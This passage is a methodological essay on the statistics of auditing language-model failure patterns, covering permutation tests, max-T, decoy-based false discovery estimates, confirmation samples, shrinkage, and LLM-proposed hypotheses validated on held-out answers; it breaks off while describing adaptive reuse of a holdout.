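BH needs valid p-values, and the normal curve may give poor ones when a descriptor is true of only a few prompts. A permutation test avoids the normal curve by breaking the link between descriptor and failure:

1. Compute the gap in failure rate between prompts with and without the descriptor.
2. Shuffle the failures at random across the prompts, leave the descriptor where it is, and compute the gap again.
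3. Repeat the shuffle *m* times and count the number *b* that give a gap at least as large as the real one.
4. Report *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Many programs report *b*/*m* instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this is wrong. If the descriptor doesn't matter, the real arrangement is one of *m* + 1 equally likely arrangements, so *b* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *m*. With 20 shuffles, *b*/*m* is at most 0.05 when *b* is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21, so the test gives 9.5% false positives when it should give 5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact, and notes that the formula amounts to including the original arrangement among the shuffles.

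The error shrinks as *m* grows, but corrections for multiple testing magnify it. In Phipson and Smyth's example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene matters, about 30 will have *b* = 0 and a reported p-value of exactly zero, and these stay significant after any correction.

Shuffling assumes that any prompt could equally well have received any other prompt's result. If a prompt has several answers, the evaluator should average their results and shuffle the averages.

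### The max-T rule

Shuffling can also control the familywise error rate. The max-T rule shuffles the failures once and computes the gap for every descriptor under that same shuffle. It keeps only the largest gap in either direction, *M_b*, and repeats this for *B* shuffles. If descriptor *j* has an observed gap *T_j*, its corrected p-value is

*p_j* = (1 + number of shuffles with *M_b* ≥ |*T_j*|)/(*B* + 1).

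Each candidate therefore has to exceed the best result that chance produces across the whole list. In the example with 40 irrelevant descriptors and 200 prompts, the largest gap exceeded 22 points in 5% of searches, so the threshold under a 5% max-T rule would be about 22 points.

Bonferroni would give nearly the same threshold there because the descriptors were independent. When descriptors overlap, as "long prompt" and "prompt with many tools" probably do, max-T is less strict than Bonferroni because its shuffles leave the tags in place and so preserve the overlap. Its guarantee is exact when no descriptor matters, but needs further conditions when some do. Like the other methods, max-T needs a complete list of candidates before testing starts, so it doesn't suit a search that keeps adding new ones.

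### JANUS and its decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for auditing language models that combines a correction of this kind with a confirmation sample. A person or another system may propose the descriptors, but the rule for choosing and defining them must be fixed before anyone looks at the errors in the discovery sample.

JANUS measures each descriptor *g* by its gap in error rate on the discovery sample,

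lift(*g*) = error rate where *g* is true − error rate where *g* is false.

The program then makes each decoy by picking a descriptor at random and shuffling its yes/no labels across the prompts. The decoy is true of as many prompts as the original descriptor but has no connection with the errors, so its lift shows how much lift chance can produce.

Let *L* be the number of real descriptors and *K* the number of decoys. For a threshold τ, let *R*(τ) be the number of real descriptors with a lift of at least τ in either direction, and *D*(τ) the number of such decoys. The estimated false discovery proportion is

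(*L*/*K*) × *D*(τ) / max(1, *R*(τ)).

This is the same ratio as in BH, except that a count of decoys replaces *L* × *t*. JANUS tries the size of each real descriptor's lift as a threshold. It picks the smallest one at which the estimate is at most 10%, and sends every descriptor at or above it to the confirmation sample. In the main audit, with 10 descriptors and 200 decoys, six descriptors passed a threshold of about 25 points. At most 12 decoys can have reached that threshold, because 12 would put the estimate exactly at the 10% limit: (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10.

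To count as confirmed, a descriptor must then have a lift of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the confirmation sample, with enough prompts on both sides. Repantis and colleagues chose the 10-point minimum before examining the confirmation errors. They point out that the minimum is a reporting rule and that a pattern can pass without being statistically significant.

A single threshold in percentage points treats all descriptors alike, although the gaps for some are much noisier. With 55 prompts, the gap for a descriptor true of only three prompts has more than twice the standard error of the gap for a descriptor true of half. Permutation p-values account for this because they compare each descriptor's gap with the gaps from shuffled groups of the same size.

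### An audit with a known weakness

For the main audit, Repantis and colleagues built 160 questions with a difficulty they already knew about. In each question, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, has to find a project's renewal code in a document full of linked tables. In short-chain questions, one table links the project directly to its code. In long-chain questions, the model has to go from the project to a vendor, then to a subsidiary, and then to the code.

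The other base descriptors are whether the question starts from a staff badge instead of a project (an indirect question), whether the tables contain similar-looking rows, whether the needed rows come late, and whether the tables appear as running text. Five combinations of base descriptors bring the list to 10. The model answered 102 questions correctly. Several of its wrong answers were intermediate keys, such as the vendor's, as if it had stopped partway along the chain.

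JANUS used 80 questions for discovery and 80 for confirmation. It selected six descriptors and confirmed all of them:

| Descriptor | Discovery | Confirmation | All 160 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | +67 points | +48 points | +58 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | +55 | +42 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar rows | +44 | +34 | +39 |
| Long chain, similar rows | +27 | +42 | +35 |
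| Long chain, running text | +27 | +30 | +28 |
| Needed rows come late | −25 | −30 | −28 |

The first row shows how selection inflates a result. The long-chain gap was 67 points on the half of the questions used to choose that descriptor and 48 points on the other half. A report should give the 48-point figure. The pooled figure of 58 looks more precise because it uses every question, but it keeps about half of any inflation from the selection.

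This drop alone doesn't prove that selection was responsible. It is about 1.6 standard errors, and three of the six gaps were larger in confirmation than in discovery.

The six descriptors also don't represent six weaknesses, since five of them involve the long chain. Each descriptor's questions are compared with all the others, including the easy short-chain ones, which can be misleading. JANUS confirmed "long chain, running text" as a group with a high error rate, but among long-chain questions, the model failed 57.5% of those with running text and 72.5% of the rest. Running text therefore went with fewer errors among these questions. Repantis and colleagues warn that a confirmed combination is not evidence that its parts interact.

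### Two benchmarks with no confirmed patterns

Repantis and colleagues then audited the same model on two public benchmarks where nobody knew in advance which patterns were real. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several paragraphs. The model got 84 of 150 right, and they tested seven descriptors, including question length and the number of reasoning steps. LongBench v2 tests understanding of long documents, but only 115 of its 503 examples fitted the audit's limits, all from the benchmark's short category. The model got 56 right, and they tested 41 descriptors. No descriptor passed the discovery threshold on either benchmark.

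Among standard tests using the same data and confirmation rule, BH at *q* = 0.10 selected the same six descriptors in the controlled audit, max-T selected three, and BH at *q* = 0.05 selected two. None of them selected anything on either benchmark. Testing each descriptor at p ≤ 0.05 without correction selected only four in the controlled audit. BH at *q* = 0.10 selected more because its limit for the sixth of 10 candidates is 0.06, so two of the six must have had p-values between 0.05 and 0.06. A loose FDR limit can therefore select patterns that would fail an ordinary significance test.

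Without such checks, a report would have listed striking weaknesses in the model. SliceLine, a program that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, found groups in LongBench v2 where the model failed 85% to 93% of the time.

A separate analysis of LongBench v2, with a different split and 34 eligible descriptors, gives a clearer example of selection than the long chain does. In the discovery sample, examples that mentioned many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest (p = 0.008). BH correction across all 34 descriptors raised the p-value to 0.28. In the confirmation sample, the gap was 5 points.

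### How often JANUS reports something false

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues kept the descriptors of each audit and shuffled the errors within both samples, so that every remaining pattern was due to chance. They repeated this 50,000 times. The table gives the share of runs in which each method selected or confirmed at least one pattern:

| Audit | BH (*q* = 0.10), selected | BH, confirmed | JANUS, selected | JANUS, confirmed |
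|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The confirmation sample helped both methods, but JANUS reported false patterns more often than BH in every audit, and six times as often on LongBench v2.

The small number of decoys explains most of this. With 41 descriptors and 100 decoys, each decoy above the threshold counts as 0.41 of a false finding. A lone descriptor can therefore stay within the 10% limit only if it beats all 100 decoys, which makes the estimated false proportion zero. But if no descriptor matters and all are equally noisy and independent, each of the 141 gaps is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that some descriptor beats every decoy is 41/141, or 29%. The simulated rate of 23% is a little lower, as expected when descriptors overlap.

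This is the same mistake as reporting a permutation p-value of zero. Adding one to the decoy count would raise the estimate for a lone descriptor from 0 to about 0.41, so the descriptor would no longer pass. Repantis and colleagues instead increased the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000, which cut the share of runs with a false selection from 22.6% to 9.8% and the share with a false confirmation from 8.4% to 3.7%. They do not claim that any particular number of decoys is safe, or that JANUS is better than BH. For a fixed list of yes/no descriptors, a formula gives the exact permutation p-value without random shuffles, so BH with those p-values is the better default.

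### What the empty results can rule out

Repantis and colleagues also simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern. The error rate was 40% without the descriptor and higher with it, and each descriptor was true of half the prompts on average. JANUS confirmed the real pattern this often:

| Audit size | True gap of 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for about 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
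| Controlled (80 + 80 prompts) | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue (75 + 75) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 (55 + 60) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

The empty benchmark results therefore provide almost no evidence about gaps of 5 to 15 points, and the LongBench v2 audit could easily have missed a 30-point gap. In that configuration, JANUS would confirm a real 15-point pattern in 3.8% of audits, and would confirm a false pattern in 8.5% of audits where no real pattern exists. The two figures come from different simulations, but a single confirmed pattern from an audit of this size would deserve little trust.

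Larger samples make confirmation more likely only when the true gap is above the 10-point minimum. A true gap of exactly 10 points passes the confirmation rule about half the time regardless of sample size, and a smaller gap passes less often as the sample grows. For larger gaps, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of confirmation prompts needed. With the same 40% error rate and a descriptor true of half the prompts, a 20-point gap needs about 70 prompts to pass 80% of the time, and a 15-point gap needs about 280. The discovery stage needs its own prompts in addition to these.

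### The confirmation rule selects a second time

A minimum gap keeps trivial patterns out of a report, but it also brings back some of the winner's curse, because patterns whose gaps look larger by chance in the confirmation sample are more likely to reach the 10-point minimum. Reporting only the most striking leaf of an honest tree causes the same problem.

Suppose the confirmation sample has 80 prompts, half with the descriptor, and the model fails 40% of those without it. If the discovery sample pointed in the right direction, the normal curve gives:

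| True gap | Chance of passing | Average gap among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 18% | 16 points |
| 5 | 33% | 17 |
| 10 | 50% | 19 |
| 20 | 82% | 24 |
| 30 | 97% | 31 |

A reader who sees a confirmed gap of 17 points can't tell from that number whether the true gap is 15 points or zero. This problem hardly affects large gaps, and in the controlled audit all six candidates passed, with gaps of 30 points or more. The simplest protection is to publish the confirmation estimate for every candidate that reached confirmation, including those that failed.

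Filtering can also raise the false discovery rate. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, consider researchers who run BH on a tree of categories and then keep only the most specific findings. An evaluator might shorten a list of overlapping long-chain patterns in the same way. In their small example, filtering raises the share of false findings from one in six to one in three, because it removes true findings about broad categories and keeps a false one about a narrow category. Familywise control still holds after any filtering, because if the full list has at most a 5% chance of containing a false finding, so does any part of it.

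Their remedy, Focused BH, applies the filter before judging the threshold. For each possible *t*, the program collects the candidates with p-values at or below *t*, filters them, and computes

*L* × *t* / (number left after filtering).

It chooses the largest *t* for which this is at most *q* and reports the filtered list. The researcher must specify the filter in advance. If the p-values are positively dependent, stronger evidence must also never reduce the number of findings the filter keeps.

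A more direct way to require a minimum gap is to build it into the test, as *Filtering, FDR and power*, a study of methods for gene data, suggests. The evaluator would test whether the true gap exceeds 10 points, using (observed gap − 10)/(standard error), and apply BH or Bonferroni to the resulting p-values. In the controlled audit, with standard errors based on the error rates for all 160 questions, the long-chain gap of 48 points is more than four standard errors above 10. The 30-point gap for long chains in running text is only about 1.6 standard errors above 10. JANUS confirmed both, but only the first is strong evidence of a gap larger than 10 points.

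### A separate sample for the final estimate

Another way to avoid bias from the second selection is to set aside a further part of the data for estimating the patterns that pass the test. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, do this for classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as healthy and diseased patients. They divide each dataset into four equal parts. They use the first to train the classifier, the second to search for subgroups, the third to test those subgroups for significance, and the fourth to evaluate the results. Estimates from the fourth part are unbiased because it was not used in either selection, but splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for every step.

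To test a subgroup, SubROC compares it with 1,000 random subsets of the third part that have the same size and the same balance between the two classes. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of BH that stays valid however the candidates overlap. Siegl and colleagues searched five datasets for up to 100 subgroups each in which the classifier was unusually bad at ranking positive cases above negative ones:

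| Dataset | Total cases | Subgroups found | Significant on the third part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 100 | 99 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 100 | 77 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 100 | 22 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 100 | 38 |
| Approval | 690 | 41 | 0 |

These searches favoured large subgroups with balanced classes. When Siegl and colleagues removed that preference and took the five most extreme subgroups from each dataset, they averaged fewer than 30 cases and only one of the 25 was significant. Favouring size during the search therefore avoids using confirmation tests on tiny groups with extreme results.

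SubROC computes each p-value as *b*/1,000, where *b* is the number of random subsets that the candidate fails to beat, so a p-value can be zero. For 100 candidates, the Benjamini–Yekutieli limit for the smallest p-value is about 0.0001. Phipson and Smyth's formula can't give a p-value below about 0.001 with 1,000 random subsets, so a real subgroup would never pass if it were the only one. SubROC's formula can let it pass, but also passes any useless candidate that happens to beat all 1,000 subsets. If all 100 candidates were useless, the chance of at least one false finding would be roughly 10%, twice the intended level. Using Phipson and Smyth's formula with about 10,400 random subsets would solve both problems.

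### Borrowing information for small subgroups

Many evaluations report a score for every topic or language in a benchmark, without choosing which to confirm. Some topics may have only 10 questions, so their scores are very noisy, and the best and worst topics in the table will often be the small ones.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, reduce this noise with empirical Bayes estimation. For each subgroup *g*, they combine its observed score *Z_g* with a prediction *f_g* from a regression that has learned from the other subgroups:

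estimate = [σ_g²/(σ_g² + *A*)] × *f_g* + [*A*/(σ_g² + *A*)] × *Z_g*.

Here σ_g² is the sampling variance of the observed score, and *A* measures how far true scores typically lie from the regression's predictions. The method estimates *A* by averaging (*Z_g* − *f_g*)² − σ_g² over all subgroups, and sets it to zero if the result is negative. The noisier a subgroup's observed score, the more the estimate of its true score shrinks towards the prediction.

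Suppose a model fails 60% of 20 prompts on some topic, while the regression predicts 40%. The sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012. If *A* is 0.004, the observed rate gets a weight of 0.004/0.016, or 25%, and the estimate is 45%. With 200 prompts and the same observed rate, the weight rises to 77% and the estimate to 55%.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method with four small language models on a range of benchmarks. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the estimates with the scores on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the method's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the observed scores and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower, and on most datasets they contained the true score at least 90% of the time. The error was typically 19% lower than that of the observed scores when every subgroup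 had 10 questions, and 14% lower when every subgroup had 50. But on the text-generation tasks in BIG-bench, where most subgroups are large, the method's error was 1.6 times that of the observed scores.

These gains come with bias. If the true failure rate in the example is 60%, the estimate from 20 prompts will average about 45%. This 15-point bias is larger than the 11-point standard error of the observed rate. Estimates shrink most for small subgroups that differ sharply from the prediction, which are often the ones an evaluator wants to warn about.

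Shrinkage counteracts the winner's curse. If the assumed spread of true scores is correct, the estimates are right on average even for subgroups picked because they looked extreme. For a single unusual subgroup, though, the correction depends entirely on an assumption learned from the other subgroups. The intervals' coverage also holds only on average across all subgroups, so they may miss the true rate much more often in unusual ones. Fogliato and colleagues warn against relying on these intervals to test a single subgroup, and say that anyone interested in only a few subgroups shouldn't aim for the lowest average error. Shrunken estimates suit a table that compares 50 topics. If the report singles out one topic as a weakness, it should give that topic's unshrunken rate on fresh prompts.

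## Can a language model propose the patterns?

Benjamini–Hochberg, max-T and JANUS all start from a finished list of descriptors, which will miss some useful patterns that nobody thought of in advance. A language model can read hundreds of answers and describe what it notices in ordinary sentences, but the number of sentences it might write is unlimited. If it reports that an edited model drifts towards Albanian politics, nobody can count the other things it would have reported had the answers come out differently. Bonferroni therefore can't be applied, because it divides by the number of tests, and neither can max-T, because it needs a fixed list.

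When a language model proposes a pattern, the evaluator can still test it on answers the model has not read. Honest estimation works regardless of how the subgroup was chosen, including by a language model.

### From answers to a testable statement

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use this approach to compare a model before and after an intervention, such as further training. They call each proposed difference a hypothesis. Their procedure has six steps.

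1. A program groups the prompts into contexts, which are sets of prompts on similar subjects. It represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and groups prompts with similar numbers. One collection, Persona, already has 135 categories, such as agreeableness, with 1,000 statements in each. The program sorts the 817 questions of TruthfulQA into 15 contexts and the 23,679 sentence openings of BOLD into 50.
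2. Both models answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings.
3. The program divides each context into a discovery and a confirmation sample. It splits by prompt, so all answers to one prompt stay together.
4. GPT-5 reads about 20 discovery answers from each model and describes how they differ in at most 100 words. This gives one hypothesis per context.
5. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, acts as the judge. It reads the hypothesis and one unseen answer with its prompt, but not the name of the model that wrote it. It gives a score from 0 (surely the modified model) to 100 (surely the original).
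6. A Mann–Whitney test checks whether the original model's answers tend to score higher. Benjamini–Hochberg then limits the false discovery rate to 5% across the contexts in a collection.

GPT-5 would otherwise often propose the same obvious difference in every context, so the program periodically gives it an instruction listing the themes it has already covered. Earlier results can therefore influence later hypotheses, but this does not invalidate the tests, because each context has its own confirmation sample. The instruction does lower the scores slightly. In one comparison, removing it raised the number of validated hypotheses from 117 to 124 out of 135.

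### What the AUC measures

Pope and colleagues report how well each hypothesis separates the models as an AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the modified one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three answers from the original model score 80, 60 and 40, and three from the modified model score 70, 30 and 20. These make nine pairs. The original model's answer scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The Mann–Whitney test uses the same count. If the hypothesis gives the judge no help and there are *N* scores, half from each model, the standard error of the AUC is

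√((*N* + 1)/(3*N*²)) ≈ 1/√(3*N*).

### Recovering a hidden persona

To test whether the procedure can recover a known difference, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model given an added instruction to answer like a certain kind of person. They used 36 personas, such as someone interested in music or a believer in Hinduism, and repeated the experiment four times. For each persona, they used the 35 contexts about other traits, so GPT-5 had to recognise the believer in Hinduism from answers about topics such as immigration or mathematics.

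On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked whether each hypothesis named the persona. Hypotheses from 65% of the contexts (about 23 of the 35) did. Every run had at least one context where the persona was named, but the rate ranged from 88% of contexts for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights. The model rarely expressed the latter stance even when instructed to.

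About a third of the hypotheses passed without naming the persona. They usually described a related but less specific trait, yet the judge could still use them to tell the models apart, with a mean AUC of 0.90. With a real intervention, an evaluator would not know which hypotheses had missed what changed.

### Three real interventions

Pope and colleagues then examined three modified models. For reasoning distillation, they compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. For knowledge editing, they changed the weights of Llama 3 8B to insert ten new facts, such as that Abel Seyler died in Tirana. For unlearning, they used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three runs.

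| Intervention | Prompts | Hypotheses validated | Mean AUC of those | Their mean AUC in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
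| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The knowledge-editing results are the best argument for letting a model propose the patterns. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union regardless of the prompt, and turned open questions into psychological tests with rating scales. Few evaluators would have put either pattern on a list of descriptors. Scores on the standard Persona benchmark, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word, changed by only about 0.015 on average.

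The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed on topic. The unlearned model more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect completions. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

The number of validated hypotheses is a poor measure of how much an intervention changed a model, because the tests differed in size. Each hypothesis got 120 scores for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. On BOLD, editing produced more validated hypotheses than distillation with almost the same mean AUC, and the larger tests may be part of the reason. Test size can't explain why unlearning produced the fewest, since its tests were the largest.

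### Statistically detectable but barely different

The validated hypotheses for unlearning on BOLD have a mean AUC of 0.588. With 400 scores the standard error is 0.029, so a hypothesis with this AUC is 3.0 standard errors above 0.5, the AUC expected by chance, and has a one-sided p-value of about 0.001.

Yet if the judge saw one answer from each model, it would rank them correctly only 59% of the time. If it saw a single answer and had to name the model, it would be right about 56% of the time, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Someone using the unlearned model might never notice the difference. With 80 scores instead of 400, the same AUC would be only 1.4 standard errors above 0.5 and would fail the test, so passing depends on the number of scores as well as the size of the difference.

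Even 0.588 is probably too high, because Pope and colleagues average only the hypotheses that passed, using the same scores that made them pass. With 400 scores and about 10 of 50 hypotheses passing, a hypothesis needs an AUC of roughly 0.567 to pass. If its true AUC is 0.55, it will average about 0.585 in the tests it passes. Pope and colleagues interpret a lower AUC in other contexts as a sign that an effect depends on context, but for unlearning, this selection effect, known as the winner's curse, could account for nearly all of the drop from 0.588 to 0.551.

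The p-values for TruthfulQA are also less reliable than the others. Its 15 contexts have about 54 questions each, shared between discovery and confirmation, so 120 to 400 scores must include many answers to the same questions. The Mann–Whitney test treats these answers as independent, so it overstates how certain we can be that the results hold for new questions.

### When there should be nothing to find

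For unlearning, none of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed in any of the three runs, and their AUCs centred on 0.50. Pope and colleagues take this as evidence that the procedure does not produce spurious differences.

The result is reassuring but fairly weak evidence that the test is valid. If every hypothesis were false, Benjamini–Hochberg would produce an empty list at least 95% of the time, so a valid test should usually give three empty lists. But a test with twice the intended error rate would also give three empty lists 73% of the time. Comparing a model with itself many times would be a better check, because any validated hypothesis would then be false. Pope and colleagues report no such comparison.

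An empty list also doesn't show that the two models behave alike. A single real difference among 135 hypotheses would need an observed AUC of about 0.60 to pass, so the test could easily miss one with a true AUC of 0.55.

The contrast between Persona and BOLD is more convincing. None of the 135 Persona hypotheses was significant, compared with about 10 of the 50 BOLD hypotheses. Significance in only one of two contexts is usually weak evidence that they differ, but both collections had 400 scores per hypothesis, and chance is a poor explanation for a contrast this large. Unlearning therefore probably affected factual completions more than answers about values and personality.

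### What a clean split cannot repair

Unlike chance errors, a judge's misunderstanding affects both halves of the data in the same way. Suppose GPT-5 writes that the distilled model "reasons more carefully", and the judge treats any answer with numbered steps as careful. If the distilled model numbers its steps, the hypothesis will keep passing when tested on fresh answers, even if the model's reasoning is no better.

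Using different models to propose and to judge gives some protection, but they may have learned the same mistaken associations from similar training text. Pope and colleagues did not measure such shared errors. They did rerun the analysis with other judges, with these average numbers of validated hypotheses per prompt collection:

| Judge | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
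| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

All three judges rank the interventions in the same order, but for the subtler interventions, whether a hypothesis passes depends heavily on the judge. Qwen may be better at spotting differences, or it may respond to cues that the others don't. We can't tell which from the AUCs alone.

Another problem is that GPT-5's hypotheses are often loosely worded, combining several claims, because the test rewards anything that helps to identify a model. One distillation hypothesis covers narrative asides, contradictory statements, step-by-step reasoning and ethical limits. The judge might recognise the model from the step-by-step reasoning alone, and the claim about ethical limits would then pass without having helped to identify it. Pope and colleagues accept that a validated hypothesis need not be accurate in every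 clause, so an evaluator who cares about one clause should test it separately.

Ambiguous wording can also hide a real difference. On TruthfulQA, some hypotheses left it unclear which model was more accurate. The judge could still separate the models, but in the wrong direction. This gave an AUC below 0.5, so the one-sided test rejected the hypothesis.

In the last stage, GPT-5 groups the validated hypotheses into themes, which are what most people will read. Pope and colleagues do not test the themes and leave that to future work. The unlearning summary, for example, lists offensive or threatening content as a side effect under "Safety and self-regulation". Its only support is one hypothesis about music, with an AUC of 0.572, which mentions in passing an offensive quotation from one answer GPT-5 had read in the discovery sample. The judge tested only the hypothesis as a whole, so the safety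 finding rests on that one answer.

### Why people should label the answers

*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) develops a framework for randomised trials whose outcomes are texts, such as patients' written responses. The framework also uses a language model to propose differences and tests them on held-out texts, but people have to do the final scoring.

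The analyst first tests whether the groups' texts differ at all. A language model reads the discovery texts with their group labels and guesses the group of each held-out text. A permutation test on the held-out labels then shows whether the guesses beat chance. This test is valid however the model guesses, provided the model has never seen the held-out labels.

Next, the model proposes a few themes from the discovery texts, each with a scale, such as 0 to 3 for how strongly a text emphasises a topic. People may discard or rewrite themes before anyone opens the held-out texts. They might drop one that reflects only the treatment, such as trainees mentioning that they attended a training course. An expert then scores the held-out texts without knowing which group each came from, and the estimated effect on a theme is the difference between the groups' average scores.

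Modarressi and colleagues give an example of why the split is not enough. A model asked to find texts about cars may count every text about a vehicle, including boats. If the groups differ in how often they mention boats, a valid test on the held-out texts will confirm a difference "about cars" that is really about boats. They call this "theme score bias". A model that scores texts accurately on average could still be biased on the theme it proposed.

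They tried the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one researcher had sorted into those that matched their own interests (group A) and those that did not (group B). Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed five themes from half the abstracts, and a different researcher scored the other half. One theme was how far a paper dealt with individual people and markets rather than the whole economy:

| Scored by | Abstracts | Group A | Group B | Gap |
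|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Discovery | 0.80 | 0.16 | +0.64 |
| Gemini | Held-out | 0.55 | 0.38 | +0.17 |
| Researcher | Held-out | 0.55 | 0.89 | −0.34 |

The split reduced the gap from 0.64 to 0.17, and in the human scores it has the opposite sign. Modarressi and colleagues do not comment on the reversal and count this theme among four with significant differences. By their standard errors, the human gap is only 1.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.09), so the true direction is uncertain. But Gemini and the researcher clearly applied the theme differently to group B. They scored the same abstracts, and their averages differ by about three standard errors or more, assuming their scores are positively correlated.

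### How many labels are enough?

Human labels are expensive, while Pope and colleagues paid only about nine cents per hypothesis to have models both write and test it. Modarressi and colleagues therefore describe a way to combine the two. The machine scores every held-out text, people score a random subset, and the analyst computes

corrected gap = machine gap − (machine's average error in group 1 − its average error in group 0),

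where the errors come from the subset that both have scored. The corrected gap is unbiased however poor the machine's scores are, as long as the human scores are right.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 held-out answers from an original model and 500 from a modified one. The judge labels 30% of the modified model's answers as endorsing deception, compared with 20% of the original's. People label 100 answers from each model and find that the judge's rate is 6 percentage points too high for the modified model and 1 point too high for the original. The corrected gap is 10 − (6 − 1) = 5 points.

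The variance of the corrected gap is the sum, over the two groups, of

Var(*Y*)/*h* + (1/*l* − 1/*h*) × Var(*Ŷ* − *Y*),

where *Y* is the human score, *Ŷ* the machine score, *h* the number of held-out texts in the group and *l* the number that people scored. If the judge is wrong about 10% of answers, the standard error in the example is 4.7 points. It would be 5.8 points from the 200 human labels alone and 2.6 points if people labelled all 1,000 answers. A judge with a 10% error rate therefore saves little labour. At 2% the standard error would be 3.2 points.

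Human labels have errors too. Two of the researchers in Pope and colleagues' study independently judged whether each of 60 hypotheses named the injected persona, and they agreed on 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched one researcher's on 83% and the other's on 77%, about as often as the researchers' labels matched each other. A vague statement has no single correct label. An evaluator can reduce this problem by turning the proposed sentence into a narrow yes/no question, such as "Does the answer recommend lying?", before anyone opens the confirmation sample. The answers also give a difference in rates, which an AUC does not.

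### How much of the difference do the themes capture?

A list of confirmed themes may still leave out most of what changed. Modarressi and colleagues measure this by comparing how well the theme scores predict a text's group with how well a model predicts it from the full text. On their 100 held-out abstracts, always guessing the larger group was right 71% of the time, Gemini reading the full text 86%, and a prediction from the human theme scores 85%. The human theme scores therefore captured (85 − 71)/(86 − 71), or 93%, of the achievable improvement. Gemini's theme scores captured 67%, but they got only four fewer abstracts right than the human scores.

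Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, approach the problem without asking a language model for themes. Let *g* be a function that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Out of a fixed class of such functions, their method looks for the one that maximises

θ(*g*) = E[*g*(*Y*(1)) − *g*(*Y*(0))],

where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the texts with and without the treatment. This can find a change that no proposed theme would have covered. But choosing the largest contrast invites the winner's curse, so an evaluator should estimate its size on new texts. The function also has no name until someone reads the texts with high and low scores and describes what distinguishes them. That description is another free-text hypothesis, and it needs its own test on texts that its author has not read.

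## What happens when the same held-out prompts are used again?

A confirmation sample can fairly test a claim only if the sample's results did not help to form that claim. Suppose an evaluator finds that a claim about prompts with dates fails on the sample, and narrows it to long prompts with dates. The evaluator has used the sample to choose the new claim, so it is now discovery data, even if the evaluator still calls it held out. Statisticians call this adaptive analysis, meaning that the choice of later questions depends on earlier results from the same data.

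If the evaluator tests ten candidates together, having fixed all ten before seeing any result, the usual corrections for multiple testing work as intended. They can fail badly when the evaluator tests adaptively, using the results to refine the candidates and then testing again on the same prompts.

### Test, refine, retest

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) gives an example that is easily adapted to prompts. The adapted version uses the 40 descriptors unrelated to failure and a confirmation sample of 200 prompts, 40% of which the model fails.

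1. The evaluator tests all 40 descriptors and corrects for 40 tests. Usually none is significant, but the evaluator can see which way each gap leans.
2. Perhaps many small risks add up, so the evaluator refines the claim. Each prompt gets one point for every descriptor on which it falls on the side that failed more often. The half of the prompts with the most points becomes the "high-risk" subgroup.
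3. The evaluator compares the high-risk prompts with the rest, using the same 200 prompts.

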